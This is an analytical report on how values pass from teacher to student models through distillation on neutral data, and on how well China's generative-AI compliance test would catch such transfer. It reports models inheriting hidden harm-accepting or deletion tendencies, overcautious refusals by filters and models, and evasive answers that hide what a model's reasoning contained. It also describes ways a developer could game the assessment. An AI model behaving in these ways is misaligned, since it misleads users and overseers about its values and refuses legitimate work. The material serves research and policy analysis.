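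Gisler and colleagues' result weakens the case for filtering by content, since a reviewer who read all 10,000 paraphrases would find nothing to remove. The other objections remain, because the teacher and student were the same model and the team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so LoRA could still be involved.

Some evidence suggests that traits other than favourite animals can pass between teachers and students built on different models. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found that a Llama teacher's tendency to delete things passed to a Qwen student even after they had filtered every deletion out of the training data.

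### Opinions in known proportions

A change after distillation does not have to come from the teacher. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared models distilled to reason at length with ordinary versions of the same models. The distilled models scored 20 per cent on a safety test and the ordinary ones scored 80. The most likely reason is that the distilled models drifted away from their earlier safety training, and nothing in the comparison suggests that the teachers' values favoured harmful answers.

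Researchers can separate drift from inheritance by training two students on the same questions, answered by two teachers with opposite values. General drift should affect both students, so a consistent difference between them that matches the difference between their teachers must come from the teachers. Two papers from October 2026 use this design.

Yang Liu and colleagues, in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, began by building models with known opinions. They took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of American opinion and kept those on which two groups' most common answers differed. This left 200 questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They took some of the questions in each category and wrote 25 differently worded versions of each one. For each pair of groups, they assembled eleven training sets, in which the first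 group's answers made up from 0 to 100 per cent of the examples, in steps of 10.

They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on these sets: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, a fully open American model. To score the results they counted how many answers matched each group's majority:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, giving the Democrats' majority answer to 72, the Republicans' to 24 and some other answer to 4. Its agreement with the Democrats is 72 / (72 + 24) = 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no leaning either way. If 60 per cent of the training examples gave the Democrats' answer, the model's score is 0.15 higher than the share in its training data, a difference Liu and colleagues call amplification.

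On questions the training had covered in different words, every model amplified the imbalance in its training data on all three subjects. A model trained on data that leans 60 to 40 will therefore probably lean further than that. Adding general training data didn't prevent this, and neither did training all the weights instead of using LoRA. On questions the training had not covered, the models still moved towards the majority in their data, but less far, and making the mixture more lopsided than 70 to 30 had little further effect.

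The training method affected amplification more than the choice of model or subject did. Supervised fine-tuning (imitating examples) amplified strongly, as did training sequences that ended with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Those ending with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, amplified least. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering stayed close to the proportions in their data.

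### Answers to ordinary questions

Liu and colleagues then used some of the Llama models as teachers. For each subject, they picked pairs with opposite leanings and had both models in each pair answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard test collections, none of which call for opinions. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which of two things an ambiguous sentence refers to, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems. They used the answers to train three smaller students from different model families: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo-2-1B.

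The students' leanings differed in the same direction as their teachers'. This held for all three collections, subjects and student families, and for every sequence of training methods used on the teachers. It also held for survey questions that the teachers' opinion training had not covered. The difference was largest for religion and smallest in the Qwen student.

Answer order is another possible explanation. A WinoGrande answer is just the number 1 or 2, which is also how the models answered the survey. If one group's preferred answer tended to come first in the list, its teacher might have learned a habit of choosing option 1, and the student could copy that habit without learning anything about religion. MMLU uses letters instead of numbers, but a habit of choosing the first option could still carry over. This explanation is less plausible for GSM8K, where the teacher writes out a solution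 in its own words and has no options to choose from.

The team kept all the teachers' answers unchanged, including any mistakes. Teachers that get different questions wrong give their students different factual claims as well as different wording, so some of the transfer may come from errors that a careful developer would remove.

### What removed a preference

Liu and colleagues also tried to undo the leanings they had created. They started with eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with the Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and gave each a final round of training with every mixture from 0 to 100 per cent.

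Whatever the model's starting point, a second round of supervised fine-tuning always brought it to an even balance when each side's answers made up 40 to 60 per cent of the new examples.

DPO left much more of the old leaning in place. Models trained on a balanced set stayed close to where they had begun, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to reach balance. Some sequences that included GRPO could not bring an extreme model back to balance with any mixture, probably because GRPO has the model write several answers and rewards the better ones. If a model gives the same partisan answer every time, all its answers earn the same reward and the model learns nothing.

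Even a successful correction can be easy to undo. Liu and colleagues tested models that had first leaned Republican and then, after later training, Democratic. When they partly reversed the last round of training, 59 per cent of the Democratic answers in one group of these models flipped to Republican, compared with 1 per cent in models that had leaned Democratic from the start. Fine-tuning on Republican answers after a longer sequence of training flipped 83 per cent in the first kind of model and 28 per cent in the second. Two models can therefore score the same on a test of political opinions but behave very differently after further training, which users of open-weight models often do.

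These corrections also required Liu and colleagues to know which leaning they had put in and to have examples of the opposite view for the same questions. A developer whose model has picked up an unknown preference from a foreign model's mathematics has neither that knowledge nor those examples. The experiment also removed opinions that the models had learned directly from examples, not ones inherited through ordinary tasks.

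### Imprinting

The second October paper, *Imprinting*, by two researchers at a Taiwanese university, does test corrections after distillation. It concerns whether a model pursues an objective when doing so puts people at risk, a trade-off that matters for AI agents. The researchers used two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people and one more inclined to avoid it. Both answered questions from a pool of 16,364, mostly in science and mathematics. The researchers kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, with one correct answer from each version. The students, all from other base models, therefore trained on the same questions, with correct answers and no discussion of safety.

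One test makes a model choose between its objective and someone's safety. The Qwen2.5-7B student of the cautious teacher avoided harm in 58.7 per cent of cases, and the student of the other teacher in 31.0 per cent, a gap of 27.7 points. For Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, the gap was 23.5 points. The two teachers were 31.4 points apart, so most of the difference between them had passed to their students.

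This is stronger evidence than the survey experiment in one respect, because wrong answers cannot explain it. However, a pair of opposed teachers built from a Mistral model had a weaker effect, and hardly any on the Granite student. Students of the opposed teachers also showed no consistent difference in how often they complied with plainly harmful requests. That doesn't show that refusals fail to transfer, since the teachers themselves differed little on such requests.

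The researchers then looked for the words that carried the effect. At each position in an answer they asked which token each teacher would choose next, given the same text so far. Where the teacher that wrote the answer would choose the token actually there and the other would not, they counted a "divergence token". These made up about 2 per cent of positions and were mostly unremarkable. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35 per cent of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, and never in the cautious teacher's. When the researchers excluded these positions from the training loss, the gap between the students shrank. Excluding the same number of random positions did not shrink it to any important degree:

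| Positions excluded | Gap, Qwen2.5-7B students | Gap, Granite-4.1-8B students |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Random positions | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

Masking removed 29 per cent of the gap in one student and 59 per cent in the other, with little effect on their science scores. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports a similar concentration in Qwen's outputs. On average, five tokens in a sequence accounted for about 70 per cent of the difference between the text's likelihood under a biased prompt and under a neutral one.

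To use masking as a safeguard, a developer must first find the divergence tokens, which requires running two versions of the teacher that differ in the value the developer is worried about. A developer that buys answers from Claude has access to only one version. Human reviewers can't find the tokens instead, because a divergence token can be as ordinary as the word "how" in a correct physics solution, which violates nothing on the list used in China's data checks.

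Rewriting the teacher's answers is easier, and developers already have models polish their training data. In the imprinting study, three other models paraphrased all the teachers' answers. With every combination of rewriter and student model, the student trained on the cautious teacher's answers was still the more cautious of the two. The choice of rewriter also affected the student. Compared with its score before any distillation, Qwen2.5-7B became 10.1 points less harm-avoiding after training on the cautious teacher's answers as reworded by Ministral, a French model, but 11.4 points more harm-avoiding when Granite had reworded them. If a Chinese developer has a local model rephrase Claude's answers, the model it trains on them may therefore pick up some habits from both.

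Further training after distillation had mixed results in a comparison of students of the harm-accepting teacher with students of the unmodified Qwen. DPO on general safety examples raised harm avoidance in all of them. It cut the difference between the two students from 16.6 points to 7.0 in Granite, but only from 14.6 to 12.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples failed badly, leaving every student with harm avoidance below 8 per cent and lower science scores.

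Liu and colleagues succeeded with supervised fine-tuning by training on direct answers to the same questions on which they wanted to change the model's answers. The safety examples in the imprinting study, which did not help, covered different situations from the test. Supervised fine-tuning can evidently change a model a great deal if the examples address the right subject. Replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unmodified Qwen's did help in the imprinting study. A developer that mixes several teachers is probably diluting each one's influence in the same way.

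The study also bears on the use of foreign models as graders. In one experiment, the students wrote all the text and the teachers only scored it, yet a difference of 7 to 9 points in harm avoidance still appeared. But the teachers' scores came from their probabilities for each token, which give the student far more information than a single mark for a whole answer. The result makes it plausible that grading by Claude could influence DeepSeek's models, but the experiment did not test that kind of grading.

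### The distance to a real developer

In both October papers, the students had at most 8 billion parameters and the teachers at most 32 billion. Leading models are far larger, and Tang and colleagues found that size can affect transfer in unexpected ways. Their smallest Pythia model passed its preference for bears to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little from any of them when it was the student.

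The teachers were also unusual because the researchers had trained them to hold strong and opposite preferences. A commercial model's leanings are presumably milder and more mixed. But real developers may collect far more text. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges with Claude are several hundred times the size of the question pool in the imprinting study. A weak tendency repeated that often could influence the student, or the rest of MiniMax's training data could outweigh it.

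Another reason Nief and colleagues' objection may apply to Imprinting is that its student models were trained through adapters, which are small additions to frozen weights, like those LoRA uses. A company that trains all of a model's weights on a teacher's answers might see a smaller effect, or none.

The political evidence is even narrower. Liu and colleagues' questions all come from surveys of Americans, and differences between Democrats and Republicans, or between two religious groups, are a poor proxy for views on Taiwan or one-party rule. Testers have found censorship in models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, but without models distilled from another teacher for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the censorship came from R1's answers or was already there before distillation.

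None of the experiments described here trains a student on a leading commercial model's answers to neutral questions and then measures national political values. In a simple test, a team could train separate copies of one base model on correct solutions to the same programming problems by Claude, GPT and a Chinese model, then ask every copy about Chinese history and family duty. A difference in the expected direction would support value leakage, although it might also reflect differences in the teachers' skill or in how they explain their code. Anthropic or OpenAI could run a better-controlled version by using as teachers two copies of its own model, trained to differ only in their political values.

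## How Chinese developers train and filter models to meet the mandate

Chinese developers filter the training data, write examples of acceptable answers, reward the model for safe responses, and add filters to the finished chatbot. Nearly all of this work targets forbidden content, so a preference the model learned from a foreign model's mathematics solutions could remain after every step.

Few companies publicly describe how they train and filter models to meet the mandate. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety results for 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The fullest account by a developer is in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on DeepSeek's reasoning model. DeepSeek first released R1 in January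 2025, and newer models may work differently.

### Filtering the data

Providers filter their training data by keyword, by classifier and by hand. The 2025 service standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China describes a keyword list of at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks under core socialist values. Classifiers can catch passages that avoid the listed words.

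The approved datasets that the state supplies were too small to train a leading model on alone, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, a summary of Financial Times reporting from 2024. Chinese developers therefore also use foreign websites such as Wikipedia, which cover forbidden subjects. Companies sometimes filter such material by keyword and by a blacklist of web pages, according to developers of the Chinese model ChatGLM cited in Woo's (2025) Wall Street Journal article, *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*.

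These filters do little to remove foreign model outputs. DeepSeek says it pre-trained the base model behind R1 on web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data, but Guo and colleagues noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A keyword filter might remove one of those answers if it discussed Tiananmen Square, but would keep one that explained how to sort a list. A developer could train a classifier to recognise and discard text in GPT's style. The standard doesn't require that, and the developer might want to keep the text, since the base model may have learned something useful from it.

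In December 2026 China's police reported problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data at more than 60 per cent of the AI companies they had inspected that year, according to Faisal (2026), in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*. The police did not say how many companies they had inspected, and "sourcing" is too broad a category to show whether the problems involved foreign model outputs.

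### Writing safety examples

The standard separates examples that teach a model a task from examples that make its answers safer. At least one reviewer other than the author must approve each safety example. For task examples, staff need only check a sample from each batch. They redo the batch if they find errors and discard it if they find illegal content.

Mathematics or code generated by a foreign model would presumably count as task examples, so reviewers would read only a sample of it, while they would read every example about Taiwan.

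The developer fine-tunes the model on the approved answers. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* calls this "value alignment training" and treats keyword filtering as an extra layer. When the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders questioned DeepSeek, Qwen and Ernie in Chinese for *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the chatbots repeated official wording verbatim on the legitimacy of the one-party state. Fine-tuning on approved answers would produce such replies, but a filter that swapped in a prepared text would look the same to the user.

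The survey experiments showed that fine-tuning can overwrite a model's leaning on the questions it covers, so training on thousands of approved answers about Taiwan can probably displace a foreign model's views on Taiwan. Anthropic claims that DeepSeek had Claude write some of the approved answers, so these may also come from abroad.

### Rewards and test questions

Developers also collect questions likely to draw forbidden answers, train the model to handle them, and retest it after each update. In 2024 the regulator wanted companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline, about half of them political. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*.

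DeepSeek uses reward models to score R1's responses during reinforcement learning. To build the safety model, DeepSeek collected responses to 106,000 prompts and had each response labelled safe or unsafe. This model scores the whole response, including the reasoning that R1 writes before its answer. A separate reward model scores the helpfulness of the final answer only. Each general question belongs to either the safety set or the helpfulness set.

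A question about caring for an ageing parent would most likely go into the helpfulness set. To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had another of its own models, DeepSeek-V3, judge pairs of answers four times each, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. V3 and R1 share a base model whose web training data included OpenAI's answers. If V3 picked up a slight preference for personal choice from that text, it may have favoured answers with the same preference, and training with the reward model would then have pushed R1 towards them. Nobody has tested whether this happened, but DeepSeek could have strengthened such a preference at this step without noticing.

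DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training. With more steps using these rewards, the model may learn to raise its score without giving better answers. That limits how much a developer can correct the model this way.

Training for other skills may also weaken compliance. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested whether models could identify risky content in multiple-choice questions covering the 31 risks. V3 got 84 per cent right. R1 got 71 per cent right overall and 65 per cent on violations of core socialist values. The test did not measure whether the models avoid producing such content, but the result suggests that developers who add reasoning skills should not assume their earlier safety work is intact.

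### Filters around the live service

Once the service is public, providers must screen what users type and suspend those who keep entering forbidden material. They also need monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service.

Guo and colleagues describe how DeepSeek's own service filters conversations. After each turn, software checks the user's question against a keyword list. If it finds a match, the V3 model reviews the conversation against eleven rules, and the system decides whether to retract the response. One rule is that responses should comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". Another forbids teaching users how to get around network restrictions. The instructions to V3 mention "universal values" but not core socialist values.

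DeepSeek measured the effect with 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and then repeated the test with prompts designed to trick the model:

| | Unsafe answers | Rejections | Unsafe answers, trick prompts | Rejections, trick prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with the service's filters | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

The table shows how much of the service's safety depends on software outside the model. The filters also made the service refuse more than a quarter of ordinary test questions. The table doesn't measure political control, because the questions cover discrimination, crime, harm and ethics, with no category for politics.

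The test even covers family ethics, including the treatment of elderly relatives. But DeepSeek had GPT-4o decide which answers were safe, so an American model judged R1's answers about Chinese family life. (People agreed with its verdicts in more than 95 per cent of a sample.)

Some companies replace a problematic answer in real time instead of withdrawing it, according to The Decoder. Neither kind of filter is likely to catch a leaked preference that breaks no rule.

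### Control in the weights and control in the service

Developers can control a model's behaviour in the weights, through training, or in the service, through keyword lists, reviewing models and other software that the provider runs around the model. A provider can change its service filters in an afternoon, while changing the weights takes more training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the weights but not the filters.

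The standard makes it hard for a company to rely on filters alone. At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled outputs must be free of the listed risks, and the standard defines these outputs as the model's text before any other processing. A provider therefore has to train much of the control into the weights. For models that run on a phone or other device, the provider must also supply a keyword filter that updates when the device goes online. A person who downloads open weights can leave such a filter out.

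American researchers who ran Chinese models on their own computers found that much of the censorship disappeared, Woo reports. In a more recent test of how well models answer questions about company reports, *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that all three DeepSeek models tested refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot, refused 20 questions through its native access route, including six about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing political. The final data contained only 18 refusals from all eight Chinese models combined, so at least some of Kimi's refusals depended on the route, which suggests a filter on a server. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion from error messages that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max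 returned for sensitive questions about Taiwan.

Some control is in the model weights, though. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that were identical except for their setting, which was China, a foreign country or a fictional one. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China, and the difference also appeared among open-weight models. They refused requests to organise people more often than requests for criticism, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. The experiments could not fully separate the effects of the weights from those of the service. But Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found that some Japanese models retrained from Chinese ones also kept official Chinese positions, even though no Chinese server was filtering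 them.

Any preference a Chinese model picks up from training on a foreign model's outputs is entirely in its weights, so it comes with every download. The download leaves out the part of the Chinese correction applied outside the weights, such as filtering, so a downloaded model could be somewhat closer to its foreign teacher than the chatbot its maker runs in China. Nobody seems to have tested this.

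### The audit of 646 sensitive topics

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for gaps between R1's written reasoning and its answers to the user. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's own API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of articles censored in China.

Only 12 topics were blocked outright. The API returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for four of them and nothing for the other eight. For another 72 topics, about 11 per cent, R1's reasoning contained words from the topic but its answer contained none of them. This was most common for questions about the legal system, politics and history. None of 20 comparison topics, such as the Maui wildfires and global warming, produced either result.

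Qiu and colleagues read this as a sign that the model is withholding information. They list the training data, fine-tuning and later filtering as possible causes. The system DeepSeek describes retracts conversations, which could account for the 12 blocks, but it doesn't rewrite answers. The 72 evasive answers therefore look more like the result of training, unless DeepSeek also uses an undisclosed rewriting step.

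But the keyword count is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. A reasoning model usually begins by restating the question, so finding the topic's words in its reasoning may show only that the model repeated the prompt. An answer can also discuss a topic without using those words. Many of the topics were specific incidents in China that R1 may have had little information about, whereas the comparison list included some of the most famous events of recent decades. The comparison list was also short, so even if 11 per cent of all answers went wrong for reasons unrelated to politics, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing none in 20.

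Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's actual answers more often lacked words such as "transparency", "government" and "fact", but also "dimension", "suggestion" and "improve", which sound like comments on a draft. V3 received only the reasoning as its prompt, so it may sometimes have reviewed the reasoning instead of answering the original question.

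An experiment on models' internal activity gives better evidence that the required answers are layered over broader knowledge. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) studied four small open-weight models, one of them Microsoft's. He located the direction in each model's internal activity that marks a question as politically sensitive in China, and removed it while the model answered. Three models then answered accurately, while the fourth made up events. The models ran without a provider's filters, so the control he removed must have been in the weights, and the facts must have survived the filtering of the training data. The experiment can't show whether those facts came from ordinary web pages or from a foreign model's outputs.

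Frank also found that in one family of Chinese models, refusals disappeared over three generations while answers moved closer to the official narrative. An audit that counted only refusals would have recorded this as less censorship. In October, Ozerov (2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*) found that current models vary a good deal and that some openly criticise the Chinese government.

### Preparing for review, and what it costs

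In 2024 companies learned what the regulator wanted partly by failing its audits. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that a special team from the Cyberspace Administration had come to its office and audited its model. The company failed without a clear explanation, asked its peers what to change, and passed the second time after months of "guessing and adjusting", according to the extracts in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. Some companies had their models refuse every question about Xi Jinping, but they couldn't do this for politics in general because the regulator limited how many questions a model could decline.

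Woo reported that by late 2025 specialised agencies were helping companies pass the review. This suggests the requirements had become predictable enough for agencies to sell advice on them, though there are no published figures on how long a review now takes.

The measured loss in capability looks small. The 18 refusals in the finance test came from 23,736 attempts, or 0.08 per cent. DeepSeek's own results may show a larger loss. During the last stage of R1's training, which included the safety rewards, its score on a set of Chinese factual questions fell from 66.9 to 63.7 per cent, while its score on a similar English set rose from 24.9 to 30.1 per cent. More refusals on Chinese subjects would explain the fall, but that stage also changed the model's answers in many other ways.

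## What China's compliance test measures and what it can miss

Appendix B of the 2025 service standard describes how to check whether a developer's filtering and training have worked. An assessor, who may be one of the company's own employees, samples the training data, asks the model test questions and reviews the company's records. The test measures reasonably well how often a model produces the 31 listed risks. It has no step for detecting preferences outside that list or tracing a preference to a foreign model.

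### The thresholds

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% clean |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% clean |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | 95% refused |
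| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

An item is clean if it contains none of the listed risks, and the standard calls the share of clean items the qualified rate. The data checks apply separately to text, images, audio and video. Keyword lists and classifiers miss problems a person would notice, which is presumably why the software check has the higher pass mark.

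Of these limits, only the 90 per cent for the model's answers also appears in the main text of the standard. The appendix is labelled "for reference", so a company could in principle defend a different method. It is also more lenient than the main text, which calls for developers to filter all their data and remove objectionable material. A collection of 10 million texts could pass both data checks with 200,000 objectionable ones still in it.

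The company writes its own test questions, and must include at least 50 for each of the 17 risks under core socialist values and discrimination and at least 20 for each of the other 14. It also writes the procedure for deciding whether an answer contains a risk. Two companies can therefore report the same 95 per cent score for models that behave quite differently.

In 2024, a laboratory at Fudan University gave ByteDance's chatbot a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4 per cent and GPT-4o 7.1 per cent, according to The Decoder. Even ByteDance's score would fall far short of the standard's pass mark, probably because the laboratory asked harder questions or judged the answers more strictly than companies do when they test themselves.

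### Why a model cannot simply stay silent

A model that refused everything would do very well on the 90 per cent test, because a refusal rarely contains any of the listed risks. The limit on wrongful refusals exists to stop this. The questions a model must answer cover at least 13 subjects, with at least 20 questions on each. Nine of the subjects concern China: its political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs. The other four are gender, age, occupation and health.

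Suppose a company writes a bank of 500 questions, the minimum, and its model refuses all 20 about Chinese history but answers the rest. The model refuses 4 per cent of the bank, so it would pass a 300-question test about 95 per cent of the time. If it also refuses the 20 on the political system, it refuses 8 per cent and almost always fails. A developer can therefore have its model refuse questions on one subject, but needs acceptable answers on the others. This may be one reason why official answers replaced refusals in the model family that Frank studied.

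This rule has a gap because it sets a minimum size for the bank but no maximum. In a bank of 4,000 questions, most of them about gender and health, the 180 required questions on China would make up only 4.5 per cent. A model could refuse all 180 and still have a better than even chance of passing. However, the appendix says the bank must be representative, and an official who read such a bank would surely object.

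The assessor also counts only refusals. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an experiment by a Slovak research institute, notes that the questions for this part of the test are not public and that the companies most likely write them. A model could pass and still refuse many harmless questions that touch on sensitive subjects. It could also change the subject instead of refusing. When CEIAS asked Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 how Australia views the international order, most of the reply was about Chinese policy, which is a useless answer but isn't clearly a refusal.

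The test is more flexible for specialised models. A company that makes a chatbot for engineers can leave Chinese history out of the questions the chatbot must answer, but it then has to add history to the questions the chatbot must refuse.

### What the sampling can and cannot hide

Suppose 88 per cent of a model's answers are clean. In a test of 1,000 questions it would give 880 clean answers on average, with a standard deviation of

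√(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12) ≈ 10.3.

To pass, it needs 900, about two standard deviations more than its average. It would get there about 3 per cent of the time.

That calculation treats each question as a fresh draw from an endless supply. A company that draws 1,000 questions from a fixed bank of 2,000 is using half the bank, which leaves less room for luck:

| Model's true clean rate | Chance of passing, endless supply | Chance of passing, half of a fixed bank |
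|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 89% | 17% | 9% |
| 90% | 53% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% | 95% |
| 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The sample is large enough to distinguish a model at 88 per cent from one at 92 per cent. The appendix doesn't prohibit a company from drawing a new sample after a failure, but with a 0.4 per cent chance of passing each time, improving the model would be quicker.

A bigger weakness is that the test pools all 31 risks into one score. If a risk has 50 of the 2,000 questions, a model can fail every one of them and lose only 2.5 points. A model that failed every question on subversion, separatism and ethnic hatred but did well on everything else would still score about 92.5 per cent and pass almost every time. The questions that a model should refuse are a stricter check. If that bank of 500 has 20 questions per risk, a model that answered all 20 for one risk would usually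 pass, but a model that answered all 40 for two risks would almost always fail.

The company also decides how to fill much of the bank. The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, which leaves 870 for the company to allocate. If it uses those for risks its model always avoids, such as age discrimination, the model reaches 90 per cent overall with clean answers to only 82 per cent of the required questions.

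The standard also doesn't require companies to keep questions they used in training out of the final assessment. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed a model's opinions more on questions the training had covered than on others, so a company that trains a model on its own test questions will probably get an inflated score.

The test questions are about the listed risks, and most users ask about other things, so a score of 90 per cent doesn't mean that one in ten of a chatbot's everyday answers is objectionable.

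### Foreign mathematics solutions in the test

The imprinting study found that training a student model on correct answers to science and mathematics questions can change how it weighs an objective against people's safety. Suppose a Chinese company mixes a million correct mathematics solutions written by Claude into a billion texts that it collected itself.

The assessor first reads at least a tenth of the company's records on its data sources to confirm that no source had more than 5 per cent objectionable content. The record for the solutions would show almost none. The assessor also checks that foreign and domestic data are in reasonable proportion, which a company with plenty of Chinese mathematics data can easily show.

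The assessor next checks the collection records, drawing at least 1,000 items from everything the company collected itself and looking for a date and a source. Only one text in a thousand is a Claude solution, so the sample has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. The assessor then picks 100 of the items and checks whether anyone had expressly forbidden their collection. There is a 90 per cent chance that none of those is a Claude solution, in which case the assessor would never consider whether Anthropic's terms of service count as such a ban. If the company had classed the solutions as commercial data, it would need a contract and the supplier's commitments, and its paperwork could well fail the check.

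Adding clean mathematics solutions can help a collection of texts pass the manual content check. A collection of 10 million texts that is 95 per cent clean fails, but adding 2.5 million clean solutions raises the clean share to 96 per cent, which is enough to pass. The solutions also contain no personal information, which the assessor looks for, and reviewers who sample them for accuracy find correct mathematics.

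ChinaTalk's explainer *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* reports that Chinese analysts call this approach "safe in, safe out", meaning that a model should not produce unwanted content if developers keep that content out of its training data. Filtering is sensible for slogans and slurs, but the experiments on transfer through unrelated tasks show that it can fail to keep preferences out of the model.

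The standard requires companies to regularly inspect their models for one kind of hidden property, backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. A general preference for personal choice over family duty needs no trigger, so there is no obvious reason why a backdoor inspection would find it.

The finished model then answers questions about the listed risks, and a slight preference about family duty would not count against it on any of them.

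The test would detect some imported habits. Inherited caution could push the student model over the 5 per cent limit on refusals. If the model answered political questions as GPT-4o does, it would fail by a wide margin, judging by the 7.1 per cent in the Fudan test. In both cases the developer would retrain the model without having to know where the problem came from. The test therefore gives developers a real reason to change imported values that conflict with the list, but almost no reason to change any others.

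The teacher model's name may be on file, because the companion data standard requires developers to record it for fine-tuning data. But Appendix B includes no step in which the assessor looks up the teacher, identifies its preferences and compares them with the student's.

### What the regulator's own testing adds

Besides the company's self-assessment, the process includes government testing. According to the Financial Times report quoted by Language Log, the Cyberspace Administration required ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, 01.AI and other companies to take part in a review in 2024. Officials put batches of questions to the companies' models and looked at their training data and safety procedures. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes several rounds of direct testing by the authorities before a filing goes through, and contrasts this with China's older algorithm registration,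 which is largely a formality.

This makes up for some of the weaknesses of self-assessment. A company can't train on questions it hasn't seen or pad the officials' list with easy ones. Officials are also unlikely to pass a model that fails every question about separatism just because it does well on age discrimination. But the agencies that help companies through the review operate like test-preparation services, according to Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

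The officials reportedly ask mostly about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping. No public account describes them asking about medical caution or care for elderly parents, or trying to identify a foreign model whose outputs were used in training. Their testing is therefore a stronger check on the same things.

To keep the test current, the standard also requires companies to update all three question banks at least once a month, but it doesn't specify how many questions they must replace. Companies must also repeat the safety assessment after "important" updates, which the standard doesn't define. Developers could therefore disagree about whether another round of training on foreign mathematics data requires a new assessment.

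Liability after launch probably influences companies more than either rule, because one widely shared answer about Tiananmen could harm a provider far more than losing a few points on a test. This gives companies a reason to aim well above 90 per cent on political subjects. The incentive is weak for preferences outside the list. The standard requires companies to have a channel for user complaints, but a user is unlikely to notice a slight tendency spread over thousands of conversations with other people.

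### Filings, failures and enforcement

The number of generative AI services filed with the Cyberspace Administration of China has grown quickly. The total was 346 at the end of March 2025, including DeepSeek, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). It reached 748 by the end of that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the administration's latest notice of filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

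The same notice reports 955 applications that call a filed model directly, through an API or otherwise. These applications only have to register with a local office. If the test misses a leaked preference in one filed model, that preference can reach many other products that never go through their own national filing.

In September and October 2026, 133 services completed their filing, more than two a day. Companies apply through local offices, which share the work, but that pace doesn't leave national officials much time for each model. Beijing's city government has introduced one-to-one guidance for applicants, and said in February that this had cut the average filing time there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That figure covers the whole filing and doesn't show how long the testing takes.

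Nobody outside the government knows how many models fail. The regulator lists the services that pass but gives no figure for refusals, withdrawals or second attempts. The clearest public case of failure is still the Hangzhou company that failed its first audit in 2024 and wasn't sure why. Without a failure rate, the 1,245 filings can't show whether the test is demanding. Most companies may have learned to comply, or officials may pass nearly everyone who persists.

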